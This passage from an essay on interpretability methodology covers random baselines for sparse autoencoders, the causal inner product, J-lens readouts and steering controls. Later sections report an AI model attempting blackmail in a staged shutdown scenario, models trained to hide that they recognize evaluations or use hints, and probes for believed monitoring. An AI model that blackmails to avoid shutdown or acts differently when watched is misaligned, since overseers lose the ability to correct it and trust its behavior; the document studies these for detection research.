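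Other comparisons have found differences between trained and random models. In a 2023 control by Anthropic, quoted in the online discussion, an SAE for a one-layer transformer with random weights also found many single-token features, but the researchers couldn't make sense of the rest. Heap and colleagues cite a study of transformers trained on chess, in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in the trained model than in a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike many word meanings, don't have to be rare in the input, so the data alone helps an SAE less.

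Part of the explanation may be algebraic. Suppose an input vector x is a sum of a few directions out of many, written x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is a sum of different directions with the same sparse z. An SAE can then recover which words are present without any learned computation before it. In toy experiments, a random MLP also made some inputs easier to write as sparse sums. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

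### Random layers that can add

Random layers can do more than pass token identities along. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, gave two-layer transformers random attention and MLP weights and never changed them. They trained only the token and position embeddings and the unembedding. Here are some of the results, as accuracy on new problems:

| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 |
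|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 100% |
| Addition of ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 100% |
| Finding the value that followed a given marker | 100% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Judging whether parentheses balance | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

The embeddings don't solve these problems by themselves, since the marker task requires moving information between positions. In one random model, a first-layer head linked each value to its marker, and a second-layer head used that link to find the answer. Fully trained models develop similar attention patterns. Zhong and Andreas explain the success as "subspace selection". In their account, a wide random network already performs many different computations on different sets of directions, and training the embeddings places the inputs in the directions where the network performs the right one.

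This works only for computations that need few directions. When Zhong and Andreas trained random-layer models to imitate other small transformers, the error rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 32. Random-layer models memorized only 4.5% of a table of arbitrary facts, while a fully trained model of the same size memorized 80.5%. On simple children's stories, a random-layer model of width 512 did about as well as a fully trained one of width 32. The random-layer model's text was mostly grammatical but rambling.

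A researcher who trains embeddings around frozen random layers creates a new model that can compute, so it no longer works as a null baseline. If an interpretability method finds an algorithm in such a model, it may be right. Heap and colleagues' models differ because their embeddings were either random or trained to work with other layers, so there is little reason to expect useful algorithms in them.

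Zhong and Andreas also draw a lesson for methods that read weights. The layer matrices of these models are random, so inspecting them alone can't reveal that the model can add. That ability depends on how the embeddings use the matrices. Methods that multiply the embeddings by the layer weights, such as MAPS, at least include the part that training changed.

### Random dictionaries for a trained model

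In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the SAE rather than the language model. An SAE's encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder holds the dictionary of directions. One baseline froze the decoder at its random starting values, and another froze the encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, each decoder direction could change as long as its cosine similarity with its random start stayed at or above 0.8. Everything else trained normally.

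The tests included two practical tasks. In sparse probing, a probe has to recognize a concept such as sentiment from the single best feature, where guessing gives 0.5. In causal editing, the experimenters change feature values so that the model gives the wrong country for a city, for example, but still the right language. The editing score averages success at changing the first fact and at preserving the others. These are the results in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs:

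| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline tested by Korznikov and colleagues matched the fully trained SAE on everything. They conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but they compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each task. Across two models, three layers and two kinds of SAE, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs each, that is a fairly clear advantage, though often a small one.

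The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Let r be a direction's random start and f a real feature perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The vector 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random vectors in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about ±0.02. This decoder can therefore learn a lot. Raising the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31 and lowered the editing score only to 0.681. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has essentially no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, but this rules out only near-perfect alignment.

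The same distinction matters for interpretability. Descriptions of soft-frozen features predicted their activations with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the fully trained SAE, but the soft-frozen SAE's encoder could still learn when each feature should activate. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 70%, so training greatly affected what activates the features.

Some random and trained SAEs get similar editing scores because neither edits well. On Llama 3 8B, one SAE with a random decoder explained none of the variance and its probe performed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The editing score averages how well an edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves the others, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. Similar scores near 0.5 therefore can't show that a random dictionary is as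 good as a learned one.

The sparse probing result is a stronger criticism of current practice. The SAE for Gemma has 73,728 features, so picking the best one for each concept will find some that correlate with the concept by chance. A trained SAE's score of 0.72 is well above 0.5 but only slightly above a random decoder's 0.69.

A good score can also mislead on artificial data, where the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues built vectors from 3,200 features that all occurred equally often, then trained several kinds of SAE to recover them. One common kind explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the features. Another kind recovered 99.9% of them, though it had no such advantage over its random baselines on Gemma. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, every kind recovered mainly the most frequent ones.

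Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs", and they recommend reporting the gap from each baseline on each test. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* applies the same principle to testing whether two training runs find the same features. When SAEs were trained with little compute, their reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between their dictionaries was within 1.5% of the similarity between random dictionaries.

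### The causal inner product

A claim that two concept directions are related, or unrelated, needs a random baseline too. Two concepts are causally separable if either can change without the other, as with male or female and English or French. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed in 2023 that a model represents such concepts by perpendicular directions, provided that one measures angles in the right way. Their causal inner product of directions a and b is

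⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. The formula gives less weight to directions in which token vectors vary a lot. With variances of 4 and 1 in two dimensions, for example, the directions (2, 1) and (2, −1) have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0.6, but their causal inner product is 4/4 − 1/1 = 0. As *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) notes, multiplying every vector by Σ^(−1/2) and taking ordinary dot products gives the same result. This step is called whitening.

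Nearly all pairs of directions are almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recounts how this observation weakened the evidence, since random concepts also pass the test. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes the same objection to later results about categories.

One of those results was that the direction for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal". A random control seemed to support it, because the result disappeared when a random vector r replaced "animal". But for a mammal vector m, the control gives

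(m − r) · r = m · r − ‖r‖²

The first term is close to zero for almost any random r, which leaves −‖r‖². The control was therefore bound to differ from zero, whatever the model had learned about animals. This makes it uninformative, because a random baseline is useful only if it could have produced the result being tested.

In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested the causal inner product on a harder task: using a concept direction from a model's representations of one language to predict the matching direction in another. The plain method finds the rotation that best aligns the two languages. The causal version whitens the vectors with each language's own unembedding covariance before rotating them, then reverses the whitening.

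Whitening could help for two reasons. The particular directions that it shrinks might be meaningful, or it might be enough to shrink any few directions strongly, which the researchers call spectral regularization. To separate these, they built a fake covariance matrix:

Σ_fake = V Λ Vᵀ

Λ contains the real matrix's eigenvalues, which are the variances along its main directions, and V is a random set of perpendicular directions. The fake matrix therefore stretches and shrinks space by the same amounts as the real one, but along random directions.

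Across 17 models and four language pairs, the real covariance beat the plain rotation 50.3% of the time, and a fake covariance with the same spectrum but random directions beat it 51.0% of the time. The real covariance improved the average cosine similarity by 0.0009 and the fake one by 0.0010. The difference was not significant (p = 0.95), so the real directions were no better than random ones.

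The average changes are tiny, so a large overall advantage is unlikely, though a p-value of 0.95 doesn't prove that the two are equal. The tiny changes also mean that whitening hardly helped, so there was almost no benefit to trace to a source. The eigenvectors might still matter in a task where whitening works.

Acharya and colleagues added 0.1 times the identity matrix to each covariance matrix to stabilize it, which could also hide a difference between the real and fake matrices. If most of the original eigenvalues are far below 0.1, both matrices become close to a multiple of the identity, and whitening does almost nothing. Anyone repeating the test should check the eigenvalues and try values smaller than 0.1.

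### Where concept directions fall in the spectrum

Acharya and colleagues then measured how each concept direction is distributed over the eigenvectors of the unembedding covariance. They ordered the eigenvectors from most to least variance and compared how quickly the direction's squared length and the total variance accumulate. Their score is negative if the direction lies mostly where token vectors vary little, and positive if it lies where they vary a lot.

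Directions from final-layer activations had negative scores in all 17 models, averaging −0.282. But random directions also have negative scores, because they spread evenly over all eigenvectors while a few eigenvectors account for most of the variance. In nine Qwen models, random directions scored between −0.161 and −0.207. A related measure is the share of variance passed before reaching half of the direction's squared length. On this measure, concept directions were well above random ones in 14 of the 17 models, about equal in two Llama models, and lower in OLMoE.

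How these directions were found could explain some of this. Acharya and colleagues subtracted the average activation for words such as "king" from that for words such as "queen", which cancels whatever the words share, including much of the high-variance part. They therefore repeated the analysis with directions from linear probes and SAEs, which don't involve subtraction. The probe result is weak support, because probe directions in Qwen2.5-3B scored −0.185, close to the −0.175 for random directions. The SAE directions are better evidence, since nearly all of their scores in Gemma 2 2B fell outside the range for random directions.

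Differences between unembedding vectors showed the opposite pattern:

| Model | Random pairs of tokens | Pairs that express a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.095 | +0.046 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.124 | +0.103 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.117 | +0.073 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.071 | +0.056 |

Random token pairs are a better control here than random directions because, like the concept pairs, they give differences between rows of W_U. But the words in the concept pairs are probably more common than average, so matching the random tokens to them by frequency would make the comparison stronger.

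This difference affects static baselines. If a "male to female" direction built from W_U matches the activation direction poorly, the model didn't necessarily compute the concept from context. Acharya and colleagues ran each word through the model in isolation, so surrounding text can't explain the mismatch in their data. Trained layers can apparently move a concept to a different part of the spectrum even without context. A baseline that passes single words through the model would therefore be fairer than one built from unembedding vectors.

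### Matching a control to the real thing

A good random control keeps every property that could produce the result for an uninteresting reason, and randomizes only the property in the claim.

| Object of the claim | What to keep | What to randomize |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding a direction | its length | the direction |
| Fit between a direction and real activations | its length and the activations' covariance | the direction, within that covariance |
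| A direction's meaning, apart from its spectrum | the size of its component along each eigenvector | the sign of each component |
| A covariance matrix | its eigenvalues | its eigenvectors |
| A layer's learned weights | each matrix's mean and variance, or its singular values | the individual entries, or the singular vectors |

To get a random direction of the same length, one draws a vector of independent normal random numbers and rescales it. To match a covariance matrix C as well, one multiplies the vector by C^(1/2) before rescaling. The choice can greatly affect the baseline. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment on Gemma, random decoders explained 43% of the variance with uniformly random directions and 57% with directions that matched the activations' covariance. For random encoders, uniform directions did better, explaining 48% compared with only 11% for matched ones. Running both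 and reporting the stronger baseline avoids having to guess which will be stronger.

When directions are added to a model's activations, a random direction may not be a fair comparison for a concept direction even if the two have the same length. In Gemma 2 2B, Acharya and colleagues found that adding the part of a concept direction along the highest-variance tenth of eigenvectors raised perplexity by 4.8%, while adding the part along the lowest-variance tenth raised it by 1.8%. Llama models showed the same pattern, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral did not. A random direction could therefore raise perplexity more than a concept direction only because more of it lies along eigenvectors to which the model is sensitive.

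Flipping the signs of a random half of the concept direction's components along the eigenvectors solves this problem and leaves the direction's length and spectrum unchanged. This fails if one component dominates. When a single component accounts for 90% of the squared length, every flipped copy has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original direction or its opposite. In that case, randomly rotating the direction within groups of eigenvectors that have similar variances works better.

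Researchers usually compare a whole trained network with either its actual starting weights (step 0) or random weights matched to the trained ones. Heap and colleagues found that the matched networks resembled the trained model more closely than step 0 did, probably because training changes the size of the weights. A difference between the trained model and step 0 might therefore reflect only the size of the weights. A stricter comparison keeps each matrix's singular values and randomizes its singular vectors, which also preserves how strongly the matrix favors some directions over others.

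One random draw is rarely enough. If k of N random controls do at least as well as the real direction or network, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1), so 19 controls can't give a value below 0.05. Drawing random directions takes little compute, so a thousand is a reasonable number. Training an SAE on each of 19 randomized networks takes far more, so such studies usually have to report the size of the gap and its variation over a few runs instead of a p-value.

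## Experiments that hold the words fixed or intervene on the model

A baseline can rule out only the explanation it tests, and another could always be tried. An experiment can sometimes avoid this problem by comparing two texts that contain exactly the same tokens. Every context-free quantity is then equal for both texts, including those nobody has thought to measure, so no baseline needs to be subtracted.

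The two sentences about the dog and the man are such a pair. A more useful pair for testing a lens is "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" and "(4 + 7) * 2 + 17 =", where the brackets come to 21 and 11. The test compares the lens score of "21" minus that of "11" at the equals sign in each expression. A fixed preference for either number, or any association with the digits, contributes equally to both differences. If the difference is larger for the first expression, only the order can explain it. The model might still be responding to something trivial, such as which number is nearest the end. Moving the brackets to the end of both expressions reverses that pattern, so a lens that shows the sums should still give a larger difference for the expression with 4 + 17 in brackets.

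### Changing one quantity

Few questions about a model can be tested by only reordering the words of a prompt, but many can be tested by changing a single number, which keeps the wording almost the same. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", with doses from safe to dangerous. They measured the model's emotion directions at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The activations changed with the dose, and they concluded that the directions follow the meaning of the message and not its surface wording.

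The number itself still differs, and "8000" might raise a fear direction in any sentence. A second sentence in which large amounts are harmless would test this. With invented activations:

| Message | 500 mg | 8000 mg | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol for back pain | 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| Salt in a pot of soup | 0.05 | 0.12 | +0.07 |

Any score that adds up separate contributions from each token has to change by the same amount in both rows, so the model must combine the number with the drug to produce the extra 0.23. It may do so with a simple memorized link between the two, but applying that link to the text is still contextual computation.

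An experiment can also keep a passage fixed and change the question before it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The J-lens showed "adjective" or "adj" at three positions in the passage when the question asked for the next word's part of speech, and at none when it asked for the word itself. The tokens at those positions were identical, but the phrase "part of speech" could bring up "adjective" whatever the passage. Adding passages that call for a noun would test this, because the question would stay the same and a switch from "adjective" to "noun" would have to come from the passage.

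### Prompts that differ in a topic word

Two prompts can have the same structure and still be badly matched. *A topic detector, not a lie detector*, a small pilot study, looked for signs that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B conceals things when its answers follow political guidelines. It paired 95 sensitive questions with harmless ones. For example, it paired "Is Taiwan a sovereign, independent country?" with the same question about Iceland. The J-lens separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.97 on proper nouns, but only 0.55 on all the chosen words together. Prompts about China that had nothing to do with the guidelines produced 89% of the signal, so the readout mostly reflected the topic. A better pair would mention Taiwan in both prompts and change only the question about it.

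Another common check is to delete the suspicious words, but the result is easy to misread. The forum post *Probing is not enough* describes a probe for whether a model believed someone was monitoring it, which had an AUC of 1.00. Deleting the prompt's tag marking the user as a free-tier customer lowered the AUC to 0.50, while deleting a random stretch of the same length lowered it only to 0.88. The post concludes that the probe detected the tag, not a state of the model. But the model also relied on the tag to tell the two conditions apart, so a real belief about monitoring would have disappeared with it. Keeping the tag but changing its stated meaning in the prompt would distinguish the two explanations.

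### The same kind of prompt, different behavior

Researchers can also give every prompt the same form and compare cases where the model behaved differently. A commenter on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* tested the J-lens this way on Qwen2.5-7B. Every prompt was a multiple-choice question with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model sometimes followed the hint. The commenter discarded cases where the written reasoning mentioned the hint, then tried to predict which hints the model had followed.

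| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| J-lens readout | 0.746 |
| Word counts from the prompt | 0.690 |
| J-lens, written reasoning removed | 0.620 |
| J-lens, random text of equal length removed | 0.59 |
| J-lens, same questions without the hint | 0.591 |

The J-lens beat word counts by less than the margin the commenter had set in advance. Word counts did surprisingly well on prompts that all contained a hint, which suggests that some questions make the model more likely to follow the hint.

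The last row supports this. The commenter removed the hints but kept the labels from the hinted versions. The resulting interval, 0.532 to 0.659, excludes 0.5, although the commenter described the result as chance. Perhaps the model follows hints more often on hard questions, and the J-lens partly reflects difficulty. If so, the 0.620 without written reasoning is hardly better than the score from the question alone. The audit is reasonable evidence that the readout is related to hint-following, but weak evidence that it detects hidden use of a hint.

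Sampling many answers to the same hinted question would remove the effect of question difficulty. The activations on the prompt would be identical in every run, so the readout would have to come from the model's reasoning. Because that text differs between runs, the readout would need to outperform a baseline that uses only the text's word counts.

### Swapping "France" for "China"

Even a perfectly matched pair can't show that the model uses the information it encodes. Gurnee and colleagues test this by exchanging two J-lens vectors. They first write the residual stream as

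h = a · v_France + b · v_China + remainder

where a and b are the amounts that fit h best. They then exchange a and b and leave the remainder alone, which gives

h′ = h + (a − b)(v_China − v_France)

The direction of the change at a given layer is the same for every text, and only its size, a − b, depends on the run. If the model barely represents France, a and b are about equal and the swap does almost nothing. This fits the results, where failures were concentrated in cases where the original concept was weak before the swap.

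Applying the swap at every position across a band of middle layers changed Sonnet 4.5's answers about France's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the size of the change. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words.

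Those prompts contained the word "France". The test is harder when the model has to infer the concept, as in the spider question, where the swap to "ant" changed the number of legs in the model's answer. On 50 such two-step questions, swaps succeeded 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

### Paris as France plus "capital"

A shared direction for Frenchness, which Nanda suggested for Qwen, could also explain these successes. The vector for "Paris" might be roughly the vector for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction.

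To see how, take four perpendicular directions of length 1: f for French, c for Chinese, n for country and p for capital city. Suppose that

v_France = f + n, v_Paris = f + p, v_China = c + n, v_Beijing = c + p

Asked for the capital city of the country that makes champagne, the model gets f from "champagne" and p from "capital city", and adds them. The result, h = f + p, is already Paris. Now swap France for China. The best-fitting amounts are a = 2/3 and b = −1/3, so a − b = 1 and

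h′ = f + p + (c + n) − (f + n) = c + p

which is Beijing. The swap succeeds even though this model has no step in which it finds the country. Getting several different answers from one swap doesn't rule this out either, because each question could supply its own direction in place of p.

The hypothesis does predict, however, that swapping Paris for Beijing directly should work as well as swapping the countries at every layer, because both swaps add c − f. If the model instead finds France first and looks up the capital later, swapping the country should work at some layers where swapping the capital doesn't.

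Gurnee and colleagues found such layers in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. Nanda considers this a good argument against the static hypothesis and the simpler idea that the vectors for France and Paris are just similar. The comparison included only successful trials, which may somewhat favor the intermediate concept, but that alone is unlikely to produce a consistent difference in depth.

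The result didn't carry over to Qwen 3.6 27B, where swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. Nanda's explanation is that the facts were too easy and had this simple linear structure. On that explanation, the static hypothesis could still be true for that model and those facts.

Anyone repeating the test can check for the problem in advance by computing the cosine similarity between v_China − v_France and v_Beijing − v_Paris. If it is close to 1, the two swaps are nearly the same intervention and can't distinguish the hypotheses. Answers such as "8", which are correct for many unrelated questions, should be less prone to this problem than capitals.

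Gurnee and colleagues also derived directions for the intermediate concepts without the J-lens. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the same concept through different clues and asked different questions about it, so that no single answer should dominate the average. They split each direction into a part made of J-lens vectors and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts, although that part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance. Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of prompts, but in only 6% when they held the concept's J-lens amounts at their original values. The J-lens part had an advantage because the J-lens method selects vectors for their effect on the output, but the drop from 28% to 6% is harder to explain that way.

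### Steering that only promotes a word

Some effects of an intervention can be predicted from the weights alone. A word's J-lens vector is, by construction, a direction that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. Emotion directions can also promote related words. When Sofroniew and colleagues multiplied their "desperate" direction by the unembedding matrix, the most promoted tokens included "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". If a model steered with this direction writes about desperate people, that may be only an effect that was already predictable from the weights.

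The problem is worse when the model writes long answers, because it then reads its own words. Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario in which an AI assistant facing shutdown has material for blackmail. When they removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. They infer that the model had refrained from blackmail because it recognized the test. Nanda objects that the intervention may only have stopped the model from writing certain words, and that a model that hasn't written "this is a test" may then behave differently.

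He still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce blackmail at the later rate of 7%, those runs should have included about four attempts, and the probability of none would be about 2%. That calculation treats the runs as independent, although they came from only six prompts. Banning the words from the output while leaving the activations alone would be a more direct test.

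Several controls help to separate word promotion from a deeper effect:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | any disturbance of that size would do the same |
| Same direction at another layer | the layer doesn't matter |
| Same direction in unrelated texts | the direction promotes the answer whatever the question |
| Word banned from the output, activations unchanged | not saying the word is enough |
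| Answer unrelated to the word | the intervention only promotes the word and its associates |

When an experiment removes a direction from a model's activations, the minimum control is to remove a random direction as well. In *Probing is not enough*, removing a known refusal direction lowered a model's refusal rate from 0.79 to 0.47, while removing a random direction lowered it by only 0.02. This shows that the choice of direction matters, but a direction that merely promotes the opening words of a refusal could pass the same test.

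Changing a word's vector is more informative when the model's answer is unrelated to that word. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' tasks, the model had to give the first letter of the number of characters in a line of text. Swapping the J-lens vectors of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties changed its answer from "F" to "S", although no number appeared in the output. The same swap didn't change where the model broke lines when it continued the passage, so the model can keep track of line length without these vectors.

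Their poetry example is weaker evidence. Replacing "fight" with "light" as the planned rhyme changed the next word from "coming" to "morning", so that the line ended in "morning light". The change may reflect planning, but "morning" and "light" often occur together, and the vector for "light" may promote "morning" in any text. Adding the vector to unrelated sentences would show how much it promotes "morning" there.

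Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities by answering only A or B, while they added an emotion direction to the words describing half of the 64 activities. They scored the choices with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The "blissful" direction raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being picked would then have a 77% chance with "blissful" and a 15% chance with "hostile".

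Neither emotion has an obvious link to the letter A or B. All 35 directions were tested at the same strength, and their effects correlated at 0.85 with how well each had predicted the model's preferences beforehand, so a general disturbance can't explain the pattern. Adding the "blissful" direction to an activity may still work much like writing the word "blissful" before it. Comparing the two would show whether the direction has any effect beyond the word's.

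### Models with a known hidden property

A readout is much easier to check when researchers know what the model is hiding. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognizes an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign gives each prompt a label. On a set of harmful requests, changing one sentence to tell the model that it was being evaluated raised the rate of the sign from 5.0% to 94.3%.

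The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations just before the model began to reason. They used ten probes, 22 J-lens readouts and activation oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about an activation inserted into them. Here are the AUCs for the version of each method with the best median:

| Prompts | Probe | J-lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
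| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

None of the methods is reliable across all four sets, and choosing the best version afterwards makes them look better than they are. The BBH scores are especially uninformative because every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, higher than any method in the table. Comparing only prompts with the same first word would be a fairer test.

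The oracle's score needs a baseline too, because the model it was built from might answer the question without the special training. With the training switched off, the same readout had a median AUC of 0.362. An AUC below 0.5 means that the predictions tend to be backwards, and reversing them gives a median of 0.638, slightly above the oracle's 0.632. The special training may therefore have taught the oracle which answer to give without making more information available. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) identifies another shortcut, in which an oracle recovers the text near an activation and paraphrases it. Prompts with the same words in a different order would be a good test for this.

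Steering worked better than detection. Adding an evaluation direction found in the original model raised the rate of the section sign on the harmful requests from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. The section sign had no connection with evaluations in the original model, so word promotion is unlikely to explain this. A direction can evidently influence a behavior but predict poorly when it will occur.

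Other trained models provide different kinds of label. *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Montoya, Haskins and Adams, 2026) uses models that add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, more often when a task looks like an evaluation. After the researchers eliminated every detected mention of evaluation from the reasoning, a gap between matched prompts remained, at 7.0% in one model and 65.3% in a smaller one. *Believe it or Not* (Singhal and Kumar, 2026) trains Gemma 3 1B to use answer hints without mentioning them. The model was right 98% of the time with hints and 38% without, so most of its correct answers on hinted questions must have depended on the hint. This model would give a detector of silent hint use far more clear cases to find than the Qwen audit does.

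Researchers can also keep the prompt the same and change the weights, by comparing a model before and after further training. Gurnee and colleagues found "secretly" and "trick" in the J-lens readouts of a model trained to write malicious code, even on ordinary prompts. The wording of the prompt can't explain a difference from the original model's readouts, but a static change in the weights can. Nanda warns that such training may make a model constantly represent the narrow subject it was trained on. If "secretly" also appears when the model gives a soup recipe, researchers may still be able to tell from the readout that the model was trained to deceive, but not when it is about to do so.
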